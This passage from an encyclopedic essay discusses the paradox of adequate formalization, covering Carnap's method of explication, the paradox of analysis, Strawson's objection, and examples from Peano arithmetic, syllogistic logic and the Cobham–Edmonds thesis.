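# The paradox of adequate formalization: when a mathematical definition captures an informal concept

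## What the paradox says and where it comes from

Formalization replaces an informal concept with one that has a strict mathematical or logical definition. Logicians have done this with truth and valid argument, and mathematicians with number and with what a person can compute by following rules. More recently, researchers have tried it with power and with corrigibility, which is roughly an AI system's readiness to cooperate when its makers want to correct or stop it. The definition has to resemble the informal concept, since otherwise it defines something else, but it also has to bring out something the informal concept left hidden, since otherwise there is little point in writing it. In 2015 the philosophers Catarina Dutilh Novaes and Erich Reck argued that these two demands conflict, and they named the conflict the paradox of adequate formalization.

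They put the problem in the vocabulary of Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970), a German-born philosopher and central figure of the Vienna Circle, a group that between the world wars wanted philosophy to meet the standards of the exact sciences. Carnap set out together the requirements that produce the paradox, but he did not see a paradox in what he proposed.

### Carnap's method of explication

Carnap first used the word "explication" for his method in a 1945 article on probability, and described it briefly in *Meaning and Necessity* (1947). He gave the full account in the opening chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), which later came out in Czech as *O explikaci* (1968). Scientists say that an experiment confirms a theory, or that the evidence for quantum theory is much stronger than it was twenty years ago, and they understand one another well enough, but nobody had said exactly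 what confirmation is. Carnap meant to do so, and he wrote the chapter because he first wanted to be clear about what kind of task it was.

Explication, as Carnap describes it, replaces a more or less inexact concept, the explicandum, with an exact one, the explicatum. The explicandum may come from everyday speech or from an earlier stage of a science. Carnap sometimes writes of "transforming" the explicandum into the explicatum, but he prefers "replacing". Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, gives a good reason for this preference: the rules for using the two concepts differ, so they are distinct concepts even when the same word is used for both. The old concept doesn't have to disappear. Zoologists can replace the everyday concept of fish for the purposes of zoology while fishmongers go on using it. Österblom (2025), in *Broadening Explication*, likewise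 describes the method as replacing a concept with a similar one that is more useful in theory.

The practice is much older than the name. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*, the mathematician and philosopher Johann Heinrich Lambert described in 1771 how to prepare a concept for redefinition by sorting out its ambiguities, listing its synonyms, collecting examples and counterexamples, and asking what purposes people use it for. Carnap credited the term to Kant and Husserl, though Kant used it for the analysis of an empirical concept, such as gold, without replacing it.

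Carnap wants the explicandum clarified before anyone proposes an explicatum, and he thinks philosophers very often skip this step. They ask "What is causality?" or "What is justice?" and begin to answer without checking that the words in the question are clear enough. Since the explicandum is inexact, the clarification cannot be exact either, so Carnap asks only that the term be practically clear, meaning that a listener can correctly predict how the speaker would interpret it in most simple, ordinary cases. Examples and counterexamples are usually enough to achieve this. Someone might explain that by "salt" they mean the stuff in the kitchen and not the wide class of compounds that chemists call salts. This clarifies the question without yet answering it. The explication is "sodium chloride", or NaCl, a term from chemistry. Likewise, one can explain that by "true" one means what a witness's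 statement can be, leaving aside true friends and true democracies. The explication would then be something like the definition of truth that the logician Alfred Tarski gave in the 1930s.

In an ordinary scientific problem, such as finding the product of 3 and 5, both the question and the answer are exact. In explication, only the answer is exact, because the starting concept is not. Carnap concludes that it makes no good sense to ask whether an explicatum is correct, since there is nothing definite for it to be correct about. One can still ask whether it is satisfactory, and whether it is more satisfactory than a rival.

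For that comparison he lists four requirements. Similarity means that people can use the explicatum in most of the cases in which they have so far used the explicandum, though he expressly permits considerable differences. Exactness means that the rules for using the explicatum, for instance a definition, are strict enough in form to connect it with a well-built system of scientific concepts. Fruitfulness means that the explicatum helps in formulating many general statements, which are empirical laws for an empirical concept and theorems for a logical one. Simplicity, the least important requirement, applies to the form of both the definition and the laws. Scientists accept complicated concepts that work, and consider simplicity mainly when several candidates are about equally fruitful.

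### Fish, Piscis and the thermometer

Carnap's best-known example is the concept of a fish. The word used to mean, approximately, an animal that lives in water, including whales and seals. Zoologists kept the word but used it for a different concept. Carnap calls the newer concept *Piscis* to avoid confusion, and characterizes it by cold blood, a backbone and gills, which excludes whales and seals.

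On Carnap's account, the zoologists changed a rule of language rather than correcting a factual mistake, although discoveries about animals gave them the motive. People who called a whale a fish were using the word correctly, given what it meant. To show how much of this was choice, Carnap imagines zoologists adopting a different concept, as exact as *Piscis* but much closer to the everyday one because it kept the whales and seals. Zoologists chose *Piscis* because it allows more general statements than any concept nearer to the original. Cold-blooded animals with a backbone and gills share many other properties, whereas animals that live in water have few others in common.

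Brun argues that *Piscis* would be a better concept for biology than the everyday one even if it were just as vague, because its extension (the set of things to which it applies) has been adjusted. He therefore weakens Carnap's requirement of exactness, against Carnap's own wording, to the condition that an explicatum be no vaguer than the explicandum. Carnap himself gives some support for treating exactness as less important. He remarks that psychologists have sometimes defined a quantity by an exact description of tests and then dropped it because they never found the laws they had hoped would connect it with other quantities.

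Carnap's other worked example is temperature, as an explicatum of "warmer". Someone enters a moderately heated room from an overheated one, and later enters it again from the cold outside. They will judge that the room was warmer the second time, although the thermometer shows the same reading or even a slightly lower one. People then say that they were mistaken, not that the thermometer was wrong, which means that the everyday word now follows the explicatum. The thermometer also distinguishes bodies that feel exactly alike. He points out that one could define temperature so that two bodies have the same temperature whenever the skin detects no difference between them. This concept would agree better with the explicandum, but it would be worse because it would complicate both the methods of measurement and the laws.

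In both of these small examples, scientists could have defined an exact concept closer to the informal one, but they had good reason not to.

The definition of a planet is a similar, more recent case. Until 2006 no binding definition existed, and astronomers had begun to find objects that resembled the nine recognized planets. That year the International Astronomical Union defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. The new definition kept eight of the nine and dropped Pluto. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a simple and largely unproblematic explication. That fairly describes how astronomers received it, but for anyone who had learned the list at school, Pluto was a clear case of a planet.

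### How an explicatum can miss

The requirement of similarity limits how far an explicatum may depart from its explicandum, and one way to measure the departure is to compare their extensions. An explicatum overgenerates if it admits things that the explicandum excludes, and it undergenerates if it excludes things that the explicandum admits. *Piscis* undergenerates with respect to the everyday concept of fish, because it excludes whales. Brun's example of the botanical concept of a berry does both, because it admits aubergines and bananas and excludes strawberries and blackberries. This would make the concept useless in a kitchen, but it does no harm in botany. Brun therefore takes Carnap's phrase "most cases" to be about which cases are relevant to the purpose at hand, not how many there are.

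Peano arithmetic has both kinds of error, yet nearly everybody keeps it. Named after the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, it describes the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. It has a name for zero and a symbol S for "the successor of", so S0 stands for 1 and SS0 for 2. Its axioms state that zero is the successor of nothing and that different numbers have different successors, and they give rules for addition and multiplication. They also include the principle of induction, which is that if zero has a property, and the successor of every number with the property has it too, then all numbers have it. Logicians usually study the first-order version, whose sentences can generalize over numbers but not over sets or properties of numbers. In this version, induction becomes an infinite list of axioms, one for each property that a formula of the language can express.

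The intended subject is a single structure, the familiar sequence in which finitely many steps from zero lead to any number. The axioms admit others. To see this one needs the compactness theorem, a basic result about first-order logic. Call a structure in which every sentence of a collection is true a model of that collection. The theorem guarantees that if each finite part of a collection of first-order sentences has a model, the whole collection has one. Now take the axioms of Peano arithmetic, introduce a new name c, and add infinitely many sentences:

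c ≠ 0, c ≠ S0, c ≠ SS0, c ≠ SSS0, and so on.

Any finite part of this collection mentions only finitely many numbers, so the ordinary natural numbers are a model of it if c names a number larger than all of those. By compactness, the whole collection therefore has a model. All the axioms of Peano arithmetic hold in that model, but the object c names is larger than every ordinary number, as are its successor and its double. Such a structure is called a non-standard model. Because it has non-standard models, first-order Peano arithmetic overgenerates with respect to "the natural numbers".

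Adding more axioms does not fix this. The argument works unchanged if we replace Peano's axioms with all the first-order sentences that are true of the natural numbers.

The undergeneration concerns a different set, the arithmetical truths. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a system of this kind is consistent, some sentence in its language is true of the natural numbers but has no proof in the system. For Peano arithmetic, one example is a sentence about numbers that encodes the claim that no derivation from the axioms ends in 0 = 1. Everyone who trusts the axioms believes this sentence, but it cannot be proved from them. Taking all true sentences as axioms would close the gap, but then no mechanical procedure could list the axioms, and nobody could check a proof by checking its steps. Another option is to let induction range over all sets of numbers, which goes beyond first-order logic.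 Richard Dedekind had shown in 1888 that induction of this strength leaves only one structure, up to a relabelling of its elements. However, the stronger language cannot have a complete set of proof rules, so some truths remain unprovable.

The first-order theory is still worth keeping. It proves the ordinary theorems of elementary number theory, e.g. that there are infinitely many primes, and its proofs are finite and a machine can check them. The theory is also an exact object about which one can prove things, as Gödel did. His result would be hard even to state about arithmetic as a schoolchild knows it, because that arithmetic has no fixed list of axioms from which a proof could be missing. By formalizing arithmetic, logicians therefore also learned exactly where the formalization falls short.

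Carnap had a different complaint about Peano's axioms, which arises before any question of strange models. He observed that infinitely many collections satisfy the axioms, including every collection arranged in the same order as the numbers, and that the axioms don't single out any one of them. Someone who knows only the axioms can derive that 3 + 2 = 5 but has no way to interpret the "5" in a sentence about the number of fingers on a hand. On his strict view, the axioms alone were therefore not an explication of "one", "two" and "plus". Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic, gave the first exact explication of those words by defining the numbers in logical terms. Lavers, in *Frege, Carnap, and Explication*, argues that Frege's project was an explication in Carnap's sense. Carnap found it surprising that this had been so hard and taken so long, given that every child understands the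 words and uses them correctly.

Comparing extensions does not always show how similar an explicatum is to its explicandum. Set theorists have defined the number two as the set {{∅}}, following Ernst Zermelo, and as the set {∅, {∅}}, following John von Neumann, where ∅ is the set with no members. These sets are different, so two cannot be both of them, and at least one of the definitions must miss the extension of the explicandum completely. Mathematicians do not mind, because either definition works for calculating. The American philosopher W. V. Quine generalized the point in 1960 from the ordered pair, a pair in which it matters which item comes first. All that anyone requires of ordered pairs is that (x, y) = (z, w) only when x = z and y = w. The set {{x}, {x, y}} meets that condition, so it can serve as the pair (x, y) even if no one believes that ordered pairs were such sets all along.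 Brun concludes that similarity has no general definition in terms of extensions. The explicator has to specify the contexts and purposes for which the explicatum will stand in for the explicandum.

### A chain of explications

Exactness comes in degrees, and the result of one explication (the explicatum) can be the starting point (the explicandum) of the next, although Carnap often writes as though explication went from inexact to exact in one step. Dutilh Novaes and Reck illustrate this with the history of deductive argument in Greece, where each step loses something.

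It begins with debates in the early Academy, Plato's school in Athens. His dialogues presumably give some idea of these debates, in which a questioner tries to lead an answerer to a conclusion through the answerer's own admissions. Aristotle set out rules for such contests in his *Topics*, and from the practice he drew the notion of a *syllogismos*, an argument in which certain things are laid down and something else follows from them by necessity. Debaters also argued by analogy, by example and by induction from cases, as people still do, but the definition excludes these arguments because their conclusions don't follow by necessity.

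In the *Prior Analytics* Aristotle then built a system on the definition. It deals with sentences of four forms (all A are B, no A is B, some A is B, some A is not B) and with arguments that draw one conclusion from two of them. Plenty of arguments satisfy the definition but cannot be stated in the system. If Ann is older than Ben and Ben is older than Carl, Ann must be older than Carl, but "older than" relates two people, and none of the four forms can express such a relation. But because there are so few forms, Aristotle could go through the possible pairs of premises and settle which of them yield a conclusion, something no debater could have done.

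Modern logicians have put the system into modern notation, and what they lose depends on the notation. In predicate logic "all A are B" is true when there are no As, so Aristotle's inference from "all M are P" and "all M are S" to "some S is P" fails if there are no Ms. John Corcoran and Timothy Smiley, who reconstructed the syllogistic in the 1970s, kept Aristotle's inferences by having every term apply to at least one thing, which leaves out reasoning about kinds that may be empty. Their versions also leave out the questioner and the answerer. Unlike a debate in the Academy, however, a formal system is either complete or incomplete, and Corcoran proved that his is complete, i.e. that it contains a deduction for every argument in its language that is valid on his definition of validity.

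It is hard to say whether the last link in the chain still describes what went on in those debates. Each step is small and plausibly resembles the one before it, but resemblance is not transitive, so the last step may not resemble the first. Modern syllogistic is a fair explicatum of the system in the *Prior Analytics*, but it would be a strange answer to someone who asked how Plato's pupils argued.

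### The paradox stated

Tarski judged his definitions of truth and logical consequence by two standards. A definition had to be materially adequate, meaning that it satisfied certain conditions drawn from the informal notion, and it had to be formally correct. *Two conceptions of criteria of adequacy for formalization* (Dutilh Novaes 2014) compares these standards with Carnap's criteria. Similarity is close to material adequacy, while exactness and simplicity, like formal correctness, concern the theory's internal properties. Fruitfulness has no counterpart in Tarski. It is also the source of the paradox, because a formalization is more fruitful the more it reveals about the informal concept that was not visible "to the naked eye".

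Dutilh Novaes and Reck built the paradox on this observation. They state it in prose, and with its steps numbered the argument runs as follows:

1. An adequate formalization is faithful to its target. It is similar enough to the target to count as a formalization of it, and to serve the same purposes or closely related ones.
2. An adequate formalization reveals something about the target that earlier, informal conceptions of it did not reveal.
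3. It can reveal something new only where it differs from those informal conceptions. Where the two match, it gives back what people already had.
4. Faithfulness therefore asks the formal concept to match the informal one, and informativeness asks it not to match. Whatever a formalization gains on one side counts against it on the other.

Much depends on step 3, which Carnap never wrote down. He treated differences between explicatum and explicandum as permissible. If Dutilh Novaes and Reck are right, those differences are the purpose of explication. Carnap's own examples support their reading, since in each one the concept closer to the original would have been less useful. It is less clear that the examples establish step 3 in general, because the two concepts in each example plainly differ in extension, and some useful formal definitions have the same extension as the concept they replace.

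It therefore matters what "differ" means. Dutilh Novaes and Reck have in mind a difference in what a person can find out with the concept, and they do not claim that the extensions or meanings must differ. A formal concept could apply to exactly the same things as the informal one and still let people find out things that the informal one does not. Brun allows for the same possibility. Even an explicatum that is coextensive or synonymous with its explicandum can be useful, because it belongs to a system of concepts in which it is connected to others and appears in general statements. On this weaker reading, step 3 is easy to accept, but the conflict in step 4 is also milder, since a formalization might apply to exactly the right things and differ only in what it enables people to prove. On the stronger reading, where novelty requires some loss of accuracy about which things fall under the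 concept, the conflict is severe and step 3 needs defending case by case.

It is not a paradox in the strictest logical sense, in which acceptable premises lead to a contradiction, because steps 1 and 2 can both be true of one formalization if "similar enough" allows some difference. But according to the argument, no one can do as well as possible on both counts. Critics of formal methods in philosophy had long made the two complaints separately, sometimes objecting that a formal theory added nothing to what everyone knew and sometimes that it distorted its subject. The paradox explains why a formalizer who avoids one complaint so often faces the other.

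### The paradox of analysis

Behind this stands an older puzzle about definition, which takes its name from an exchange of 1942. The American philosopher C. H. Langford contributed an essay to a volume on G. E. Moore, the Cambridge philosopher who had made the analysis of concepts a central business of philosophy, and Moore replied to it in the same volume. An analysis explains one concept, the analysandum, by means of an expression, the analysans. In its simplest form the paradox of analysis has two premises:

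1. If an analysis is correct, the analysans is identical in meaning to the analysandum.
2. If an analysis is informative, the analysans differs in some way from the analysandum.

According to the paradox of analysis, no analysis is both correct and informative. The stock example is that a brother is a male sibling. If "brother" and "male sibling" mean the same, then saying that a brother is a male sibling is apparently just saying that a brother is a brother, which is uninformative. If they do not mean the same, the analysis is wrong.

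Dutilh Novaes and Reck regard their paradox as a descendant of the paradox of analysis, but the two differ in ways that affect what would count as a solution. Analysis requires two concepts to be identical, which they either are or aren't, so the older paradox concludes that no informative analysis succeeds. Because formalization requires only similarity, which comes in degrees, someone can fully accept the paradox of adequate formalization and still believe that many formalizations are adequate, each with some loss that its users accept.

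They also differ in what the new information is about. An analysis is supposed to inform people about a concept they already have, and the puzzle is how there could be anything left to learn about it. Carnap's explications inform people about fish and heat, and nobody knows everything about heat just by understanding the word "warm". New results are easy to find in this case, but it is hard to say why they are about the original subject. For example, non-standard models are a discovery, but a number theorist may well ask whether the discovery is about the numbers or only about first-order sentences.

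Carnap referred to the exchange between Langford and Moore in 1947, and his method offers a way out of their puzzle by giving up the demand for identity. An explicatum need not mean the same as the explicandum, so it can be informative. This resolves the paradox of analysis, at least for anyone content to replace a concept where Moore wanted to understand it. The paradox of adequate formalization remains, because the explicatum must still be similar to the explicandum in some way. Without that requirement, there would be no answer to P. F. Strawson's 1963 objection that replacing a concept changes the subject.

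## Answers to the paradox

### Changing the subject

Strawson, an Oxford philosopher who studied how ordinary concepts work, published his objection in a volume about Carnap, and Carnap replied in the same volume. Strawson objected to explication as a way of solving philosophical problems, though not to zoologists redefining "fish". He thought philosophical problems typically arise from concepts used outside science and trouble people who already use those concepts correctly. Suppose an object feels warm to one person and cold to another. Someone may wonder whether the object itself is neither, even though they use both words correctly. A philosopher who offers them the concept of temperature has taught them some physics, but has not explained how the feel of an object is related to the object. Strawson compared this to giving a physiology textbook to a man who says, with a sigh, that he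 wishes he understood the human heart.

Carnap replied that people know their own words less well than they think. They use a word without difficulty in most cases and conclude that they have mastered it, until an unusual case leads them into a contradiction. His example was Zeno's puzzles about motion. To cross a room, a runner must cover half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on without end. Every stretch takes some time, so it can seem that the runner never arrives. But if the whole crossing takes one minute at a steady speed, the stretches take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of a minute, and the first n stretches take 1 − 1/2ⁿ minutes in total. This total never exceeds 1 and comes as close to 1 as anyone likes, so mathematicians say that the infinite series has the sum 1. The puzzle was stated in everyday language, but people needed the concept of a limit to find the error, which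 is the assumption that infinitely many positive amounts must add up to an infinite amount.

Carnap also held that an explicatum does not change the subject, because it serves the purposes of the old concept, or at least those that prompted the explication. He compared natural language to a pocketknife, which is useful for many things but too crude for some. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices of tissue does not evade a problem by using a microtome, a machine made for cutting them, instead of a pocketknife.

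Patrick Maher, who defended explication in 2007, thought this comparison failed. Nobody criticizes the bacteriologist, because the bacteriologist's problem is not about the pocketknife, whereas Strawson's questioner wants to understand the pocketknife itself. Österblom answers by returning to Zeno. Perhaps nothing could satisfy the questioner, because everyday talk about infinity produced the puzzle and more such talk will not remove it.

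That answer is convincing for Zeno, whose argument ends in a claim everyone wants to reject, so we can tell when the new concept has succeeded. It is less convincing for the warm object, because temperature settles whether the object has changed, but the question was about the feeling. Brun concedes to Strawson that if someone wants to understand the old concept itself, replacing it does not help, or helps only indirectly, by exposing ambiguities in it. Whether Carnap's reply works therefore depends on the purpose. Two people may judge the same formal definition differently because one wants to use the concept and the other wants to know what the concept was.

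Philosophers in conceptual engineering, the study of how to revise concepts deliberately, still argue about Strawson's objection. Herman Cappelen devoted three chapters of *Fixing Language* (2018) to it, while Steffen Koch argued in 2023 that conceptual engineers should stop worrying about it. Huang (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering, Folk Commitments, and Reflective Equilibrium*, describes one prevailing solution, which holds that the subject stays the same as long as the new concept serves the old one's function. That is close to what Carnap said. But Huang points out that a concept's function is a theoretical notion. Strawson and Carnap could have agreed that function matters and still disagreed about the function of the word "warm".

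### How much similarity has to count

Carnap had already given up the demand that the new concept be identical to the old one, and he accepted large departures if the new concept was fruitful. This leaves open how large a departure is acceptable. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) gives the example of defining intelligence as the time a person needs to run 100 metres. The definition is exact and simple, and it might even be fruitful, since running times are connected with age, training and muscle, but it would still be a very bad definition of intelligence. The paper concludes that an explicator may sacrifice some similarity for fruitfulness only if the explicatum can still be used in most cases where people used the explicandum.

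Carnap's own wording, "most cases", does not fit his own example very well. He said that the everyday concept of fish and the zoologists' *Piscis* do not even approximately coincide. If so, either his best example fails his first requirement, similarity, or "most cases" cannot mean a majority of the animals. Brun suggests that only the cases relevant to the purpose count. This removes the inconsistency, but the minimum amount of similarity must then be set separately for each explication.

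Carnap gave no rule for weighing the four requirements against each other, except that simplicity comes last, and his readers have proposed different rules. The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon took exactness to be the whole point. Jonah Schupbach reads Carnap as wanting an explicatum as similar to the explicandum as fruitfulness allows. Erik Olsson wants all four requirements satisfied together as well as possible, with the purpose of the inquiry setting their weights. An explication of knowledge for programmers, for example, may have to be more exact than one for other work. For Mark Pinder, a concept must first have enough of all four qualities to be a candidate, and fruitfulness then decides among the candidates.

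Österblom thinks part of this disagreement comes from confusing two purposes of explication. The immediate purpose is to obtain a concept that is similar enough to the old one, more exact, and suited to formulating general statements. The ultimate purpose is the knowledge people later gain by using the concept, and pursuing it is a job for a whole research community that may continue indefinitely. He accuses Dutilh Novaes and Reck of conflating the two when they explain fruitfulness as the production of new knowledge. On his account, someone who constructs an exact and promising concept has finished the task even if nobody has yet discovered anything with it.

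If he is right, step 2 of the paradox is too strong. It requires an adequate formalization to reveal something new, but when a formalization is adopted, one can only require that it be likely to do so. The tension survives in a weaker form, because a concept may have to depart from ordinary usage to be promising. It changes further on Österblom's own reading of Carnap, in which similarity and increased exactness make something an explication, while fruitfulness makes an explication good. Someone who pursues fruitfulness too far then ends up with a useful concept that is no longer an explication.

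An anonymous referee suggested to Dutilh Novaes and Reck that they had found only a trade-off. Criteria often conflict without producing a paradox. For example, an engineer who wants a beam to be both light and strong has to give up some of one for the other. Dutilh Novaes and Reck reported the suggestion in a footnote but declined it, arguing that similarity remains significant both for Carnap and for formalization in general.

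That reason is weak as stated, because a trade-off requires that both things matter. They give a better one in their main text, that an imperfect match is the very goal of a fruitful explication. The engineer would accept a beam that was both lighter and stronger, and a new alloy might provide one. But if a formalization is informative because it differs from the informal concept, no comparable improvement is possible, since a perfect match would remove the source of the information. So the referee's reading and theirs differ over step 3 of the paradox, the claim that a formalization can reveal something new only where it differs from what people already had.

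### Formulas against experts

Dutilh Novaes and Reck do not think the tension is a reason to stop formalizing, because they see formalisms as tools that correct human reasoning. A doctor who has diagnosed a disease in one patient is more likely to diagnose it in another on the same day, for no good reason. Applying a formula mechanically prevents this, since the same inputs always give the same result. The mismatch between formal and informal reasoning is then welcome, because the mistakes happen in the informal reasoning.

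Their evidence concerns statistical prediction rules, simple formulas that researchers fit to past data and use to predict new cases. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared such rules with the judgment of trained professionals. In a typical study, counselors predicted first-year students' end-of-year grades. They interviewed each student for 45 minutes and had the student's high school grades, several aptitude tests and a four-page personal statement. The formula used only the high school grades and one aptitude test, but was more accurate than 11 of the 14 counselors.

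The Goldberg Rule predicts from a patient's results on a standard personality questionnaire whether the patient is neurotic or psychotic. It is right in 70% of cases, while clinicians are right in 55 to 67%. The economist Orley Ashenfelter devised a similar formula for red Bordeaux, which takes many years to mature but usually goes on sale young. It predicts the later price of a vintage from the summer temperature, the rain at harvest time and the rainfall of the previous winter. According to Dutilh Novaes and Reck, the formula is more than 90% accurate and clearly better than the opinions of people who taste the young wine.

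They sum up the research by saying that the rules do better than human judgment in about 60% of comparisons and equally well in the other 40%. Reviews of the literature support a weaker claim. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, covered 136 studies and found the mechanical method "almost invariably" equal or superior, which implies some exceptions, whereas the 60/40 summary allows none. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. The advantage is real and the rules are cheap to use, but they did substantially better in only 33 to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

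It is less clear what this evidence shows about definitions. Dutilh Novaes and Reck concede that statistical prediction rules are not explications, because nobody designs them to introduce a new concept and they hardly need to resemble the expert's way of thinking. The rules also differ from explications in that their predictions can be checked, which counts against using them to defend explication. The student's grade at the end of the year shows whether the formula was right. A patient whom the Goldberg Rule classifies as psychotic may turn out not to be, because the rule predicts psychosis rather than defining it. But *Piscis* cannot be wrong about which animals are *Piscis*, and no later event would show the zoologists' concept to be more accurate than the fishmonger's.

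The studies therefore support only the claim that when people can check the answer to a question, following a formula often gives a better answer than relying on judgment, even though the formula leaves out most of what an expert considers. They are not evidence that a formal definition of validity or power is a better guide to those concepts than judgment, because there is no later result, like the grade at the end of the year, to check the definition against.

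### Formal systems as models

Some philosophers of logic treat a formal system as a model, in the way that point masses are a physicist's model of the planets. The physicist knows that planets have a size, and so does not conclude from the model that they have none. The American logician Stewart Shapiro proposed that formal languages are models of natural languages and of the reasoning people do in them. Some features of a formal system represent features of its target, and others are artifacts of the mathematics that represent nothing.

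Roy Cook applied the distinction to vagueness in 2002. One theory of vague words allows a sentence such as "Harry is bald" to have any degree of truth from 0 to 1. Critics object that it is absurd for the sentence to be true to degree 0.613 and not 0.614, and that the theory replaces vagueness with the wrong kind of precision. Cook replies that the third decimal is an artifact of the model, but that the model does represent real features of vagueness, such as that truth comes in degrees and that one man is a much clearer case of baldness than another.

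The distinction between representing features and artifacts resolves the paradox, because a formalization can be faithful in its representing features and differ from its target in other ways without being in error. For example, Zermelo's set for the number two has one member, while von Neumann's has two. Both constructions model the natural numbers equally well, so the number of members is an artifact.

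But this test needs at least two good models, and often there is only one. If a single formal system yields a surprising result about an informal concept, we have only the informal concept to help us decide whether the result is true of the concept or an artifact of the mathematics. We learn little if the result agrees with what we already thought, and we can always call it an artifact if it doesn't. The tension between faithfulness and novelty then returns as the problem of deciding which features of the model belong to the concept.

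Timothy Williamson's account of model-building, set out in a 2017 essay, eases the problem without removing it. He would not judge a model by checking each feature against intuition. In the standard models of epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, people know every logical consequence of what they know. No human being does, but logicians have still learned from these models, for instance about whether someone who knows something must also know that they know it. Williamson argues that a counterexample of this kind does not refute the model, which is displaced by a better model instead. This is good advice for a field with several competing models, but where a definition has no rivals, it gives little protection against mistaking an artifact of the definition for a discovery.

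### Adjusting both sides

In all the answers so far, the informal concept is fixed and the question is how well the formal one matches it. In the 1950s, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman described a different procedure, which John Rawls later named reflective equilibrium. Goodman used it to explain what justifies the rules of inference. He said that people give up a rule if it permits an inference they are unwilling to accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. They keep adjusting until rules and inferences agree, and in Goodman's view this agreement is the only justification either needs.

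Brun has argued that explication should work in the same way. In Carnap's account, the explicator clarifies the old concept, introduces the new one and then checks the result, but in practice a failed definition often shows that the old concept was ambiguous and has to be clarified again. The new concept may also change how people use the old word. Few English speakers today would call a whale a fish, so a difference that once counted against *Piscis* has mostly disappeared. Brun also thinks that single concepts are too small a unit for explication, since a definition always uses other concepts and its merits depend on the theory it belongs to.

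Peregrin and Svoboda (2013), in *Criteria for logical formalization*, reach the same conclusion about translating ordinary arguments into logical notation. *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019) compares two of the principles they use to soundness and completeness. Under the principle of reliability, a formula is adequate for a sentence only if the valid argument forms that contain the formula never produce an ordinary argument that is intuitively wrong. Under the principle of ambitiousness, a formula is better if it makes valid more of the intuitively correct arguments that contain the sentence.

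If a beginner treats "nobody" as a name and formalizes "Nobody came" as Cn, the formula is unreliable because it entails ∃x Cx, "Somebody came". Using a single letter p for the whole sentence is reliable but not ambitious, because p has no inner structure from which anything could follow. The usual formula, ¬∃x Cx, satisfies both principles, since it blocks the bad inference and makes it valid to conclude that Ann did not come. Reliability limits overgeneration and ambitiousness limits undergeneration, and in this example improving one does not worsen the other.

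In other examples, logicians have to choose what to give up. Most have given up the Aristotelian inferences that fail when a term is empty, while Corcoran and Smiley kept those inferences and gave up empty terms. Both sides have brought rules and judgments into agreement, but with different results, and the procedure doesn't determine which is right.

A more serious worry for the paradox is that if people may revise the informal concept until it fits the formal one, a good fit at the end shows little about whether the formalization was faithful to the original concept. To keep the procedure from succeeding too easily, Brun adds a requirement that the result respect people's initial commitments, separate from the requirement that rules and judgments agree. This brings back Carnap's similarity requirement and the old question of how much similarity to give up for a better theory. Beisbart and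 Brun (2024), in *Is There a Defensible Conception of Reflective Equilibrium?*, examine the main objections to the method in general, asking what standard each presupposes and what features the method would need to meet it.

### Whether new information requires a mismatch

Several of these answers depend on how step 3 is read. On the weaker reading, new information requires only that people can prove or find out more with the formal concept than with the informal one. On the stronger reading, it requires that the two concepts differ in extension.

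In school arithmetic, a whole number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is, so the two concepts have the same extension. The digits of 71,412 add up to 15, which makes it easy to see that the number is divisible by 3, and few people could see this as easily by dividing. Both concepts were exact from the start, so this is not a formalization, but it shows that a second concept can be informative even when it has the same extension as the first.

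Arithmetic with the strong form of induction comes closer to what is needed, because it has no non-standard models. It is informative all the same. Define addition by two rules, a + 0 = a and a + Sb = S(a + b). Every child knows that 0 + b = b as well, but neither rule states it, and it takes an induction to prove it:

1. For b = 0, the first rule gives 0 + 0 = 0.
2. Suppose that 0 + b = b. Then the second rule gives 0 + Sb = S(0 + b) = Sb, so the claim holds for the next number too.

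Proving that 0 + b = b for every b requires induction, because some structures satisfy all the other axioms but contain a b for which 0 + b differs from b. Someone who only knew how to count could not have said that this fact depends on induction. We therefore learn something new from the formal concept, although it doesn't change which things are numbers.

In other cases people do accept a mismatch in exchange for the gain. Computer scientists often identify the problems that a computer can feasibly solve with those that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps for an input of length n is at most a constant times some fixed power of n. This identification is called the Cobham–Edmonds thesis, after Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds. It overgenerates, because an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as feasible although it needs more than 10³⁰ steps for an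 input of length 2. It also undergenerates, because an algorithm that takes 1.001ⁿ steps does not run in polynomial time although it handles an input of length 10,000 in about 22,000 steps.

A stricter limit, say n³, would exclude the absurd cases, but it would also let two feasible procedures combine into an infeasible one. If one algorithm turns an input of length n into an output of length n³, and a second algorithm processes that output in a number of steps equal to the cube of its length, together they need about n⁹ steps. The polynomial definition avoids this problem by admitting powers of any size, since a power of a power is again a power. A chain of feasible procedures is therefore feasible, and much of the theory rests on this fact. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) places feasibility among the concepts for which formalization sharpens one use of an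 ambiguous notion at the expense of others, and finds it difficult to explicate as convincingly as Turing explicated effective procedure.

A mismatch alone achieves nothing. For example, the psychologists' exactly defined quantities led to no laws. A mismatch in extension is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for new information, although for some concepts, such as feasibility, it does seem to be necessary.

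Defenders of step 3 could reply that an exact definition of a vague concept always changes its extension, because it draws a line where the concept has none. For example, a law that makes people adults at 18 decides many cases that the everyday word "adult" leaves open. But deciding an open case does not contradict the everyday meaning. A definition that agrees with every clear case and settles some unclear ones adds to the concept without getting anything wrong, which is a much smaller change than no longer counting whales as fish.

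If the mismatch lies only in what people can prove, step 4 of the paradox does not follow. A faithful formalization has to do the work of the informal concept, and doing more than that does not make it less faithful. The conflict arises only if being able to prove more requires changing which cases the concept covers, and this has to be checked for each concept. Checking is easy for divisibility by 3, because both descriptions are exact and their agreement is a theorem. It takes a different kind of argument when one of the two concepts has no definition to reason from. Effective calculability is such a concept, though many logicians regard it as a case of perfect agreement.

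## Logical validity and the squeezing argument

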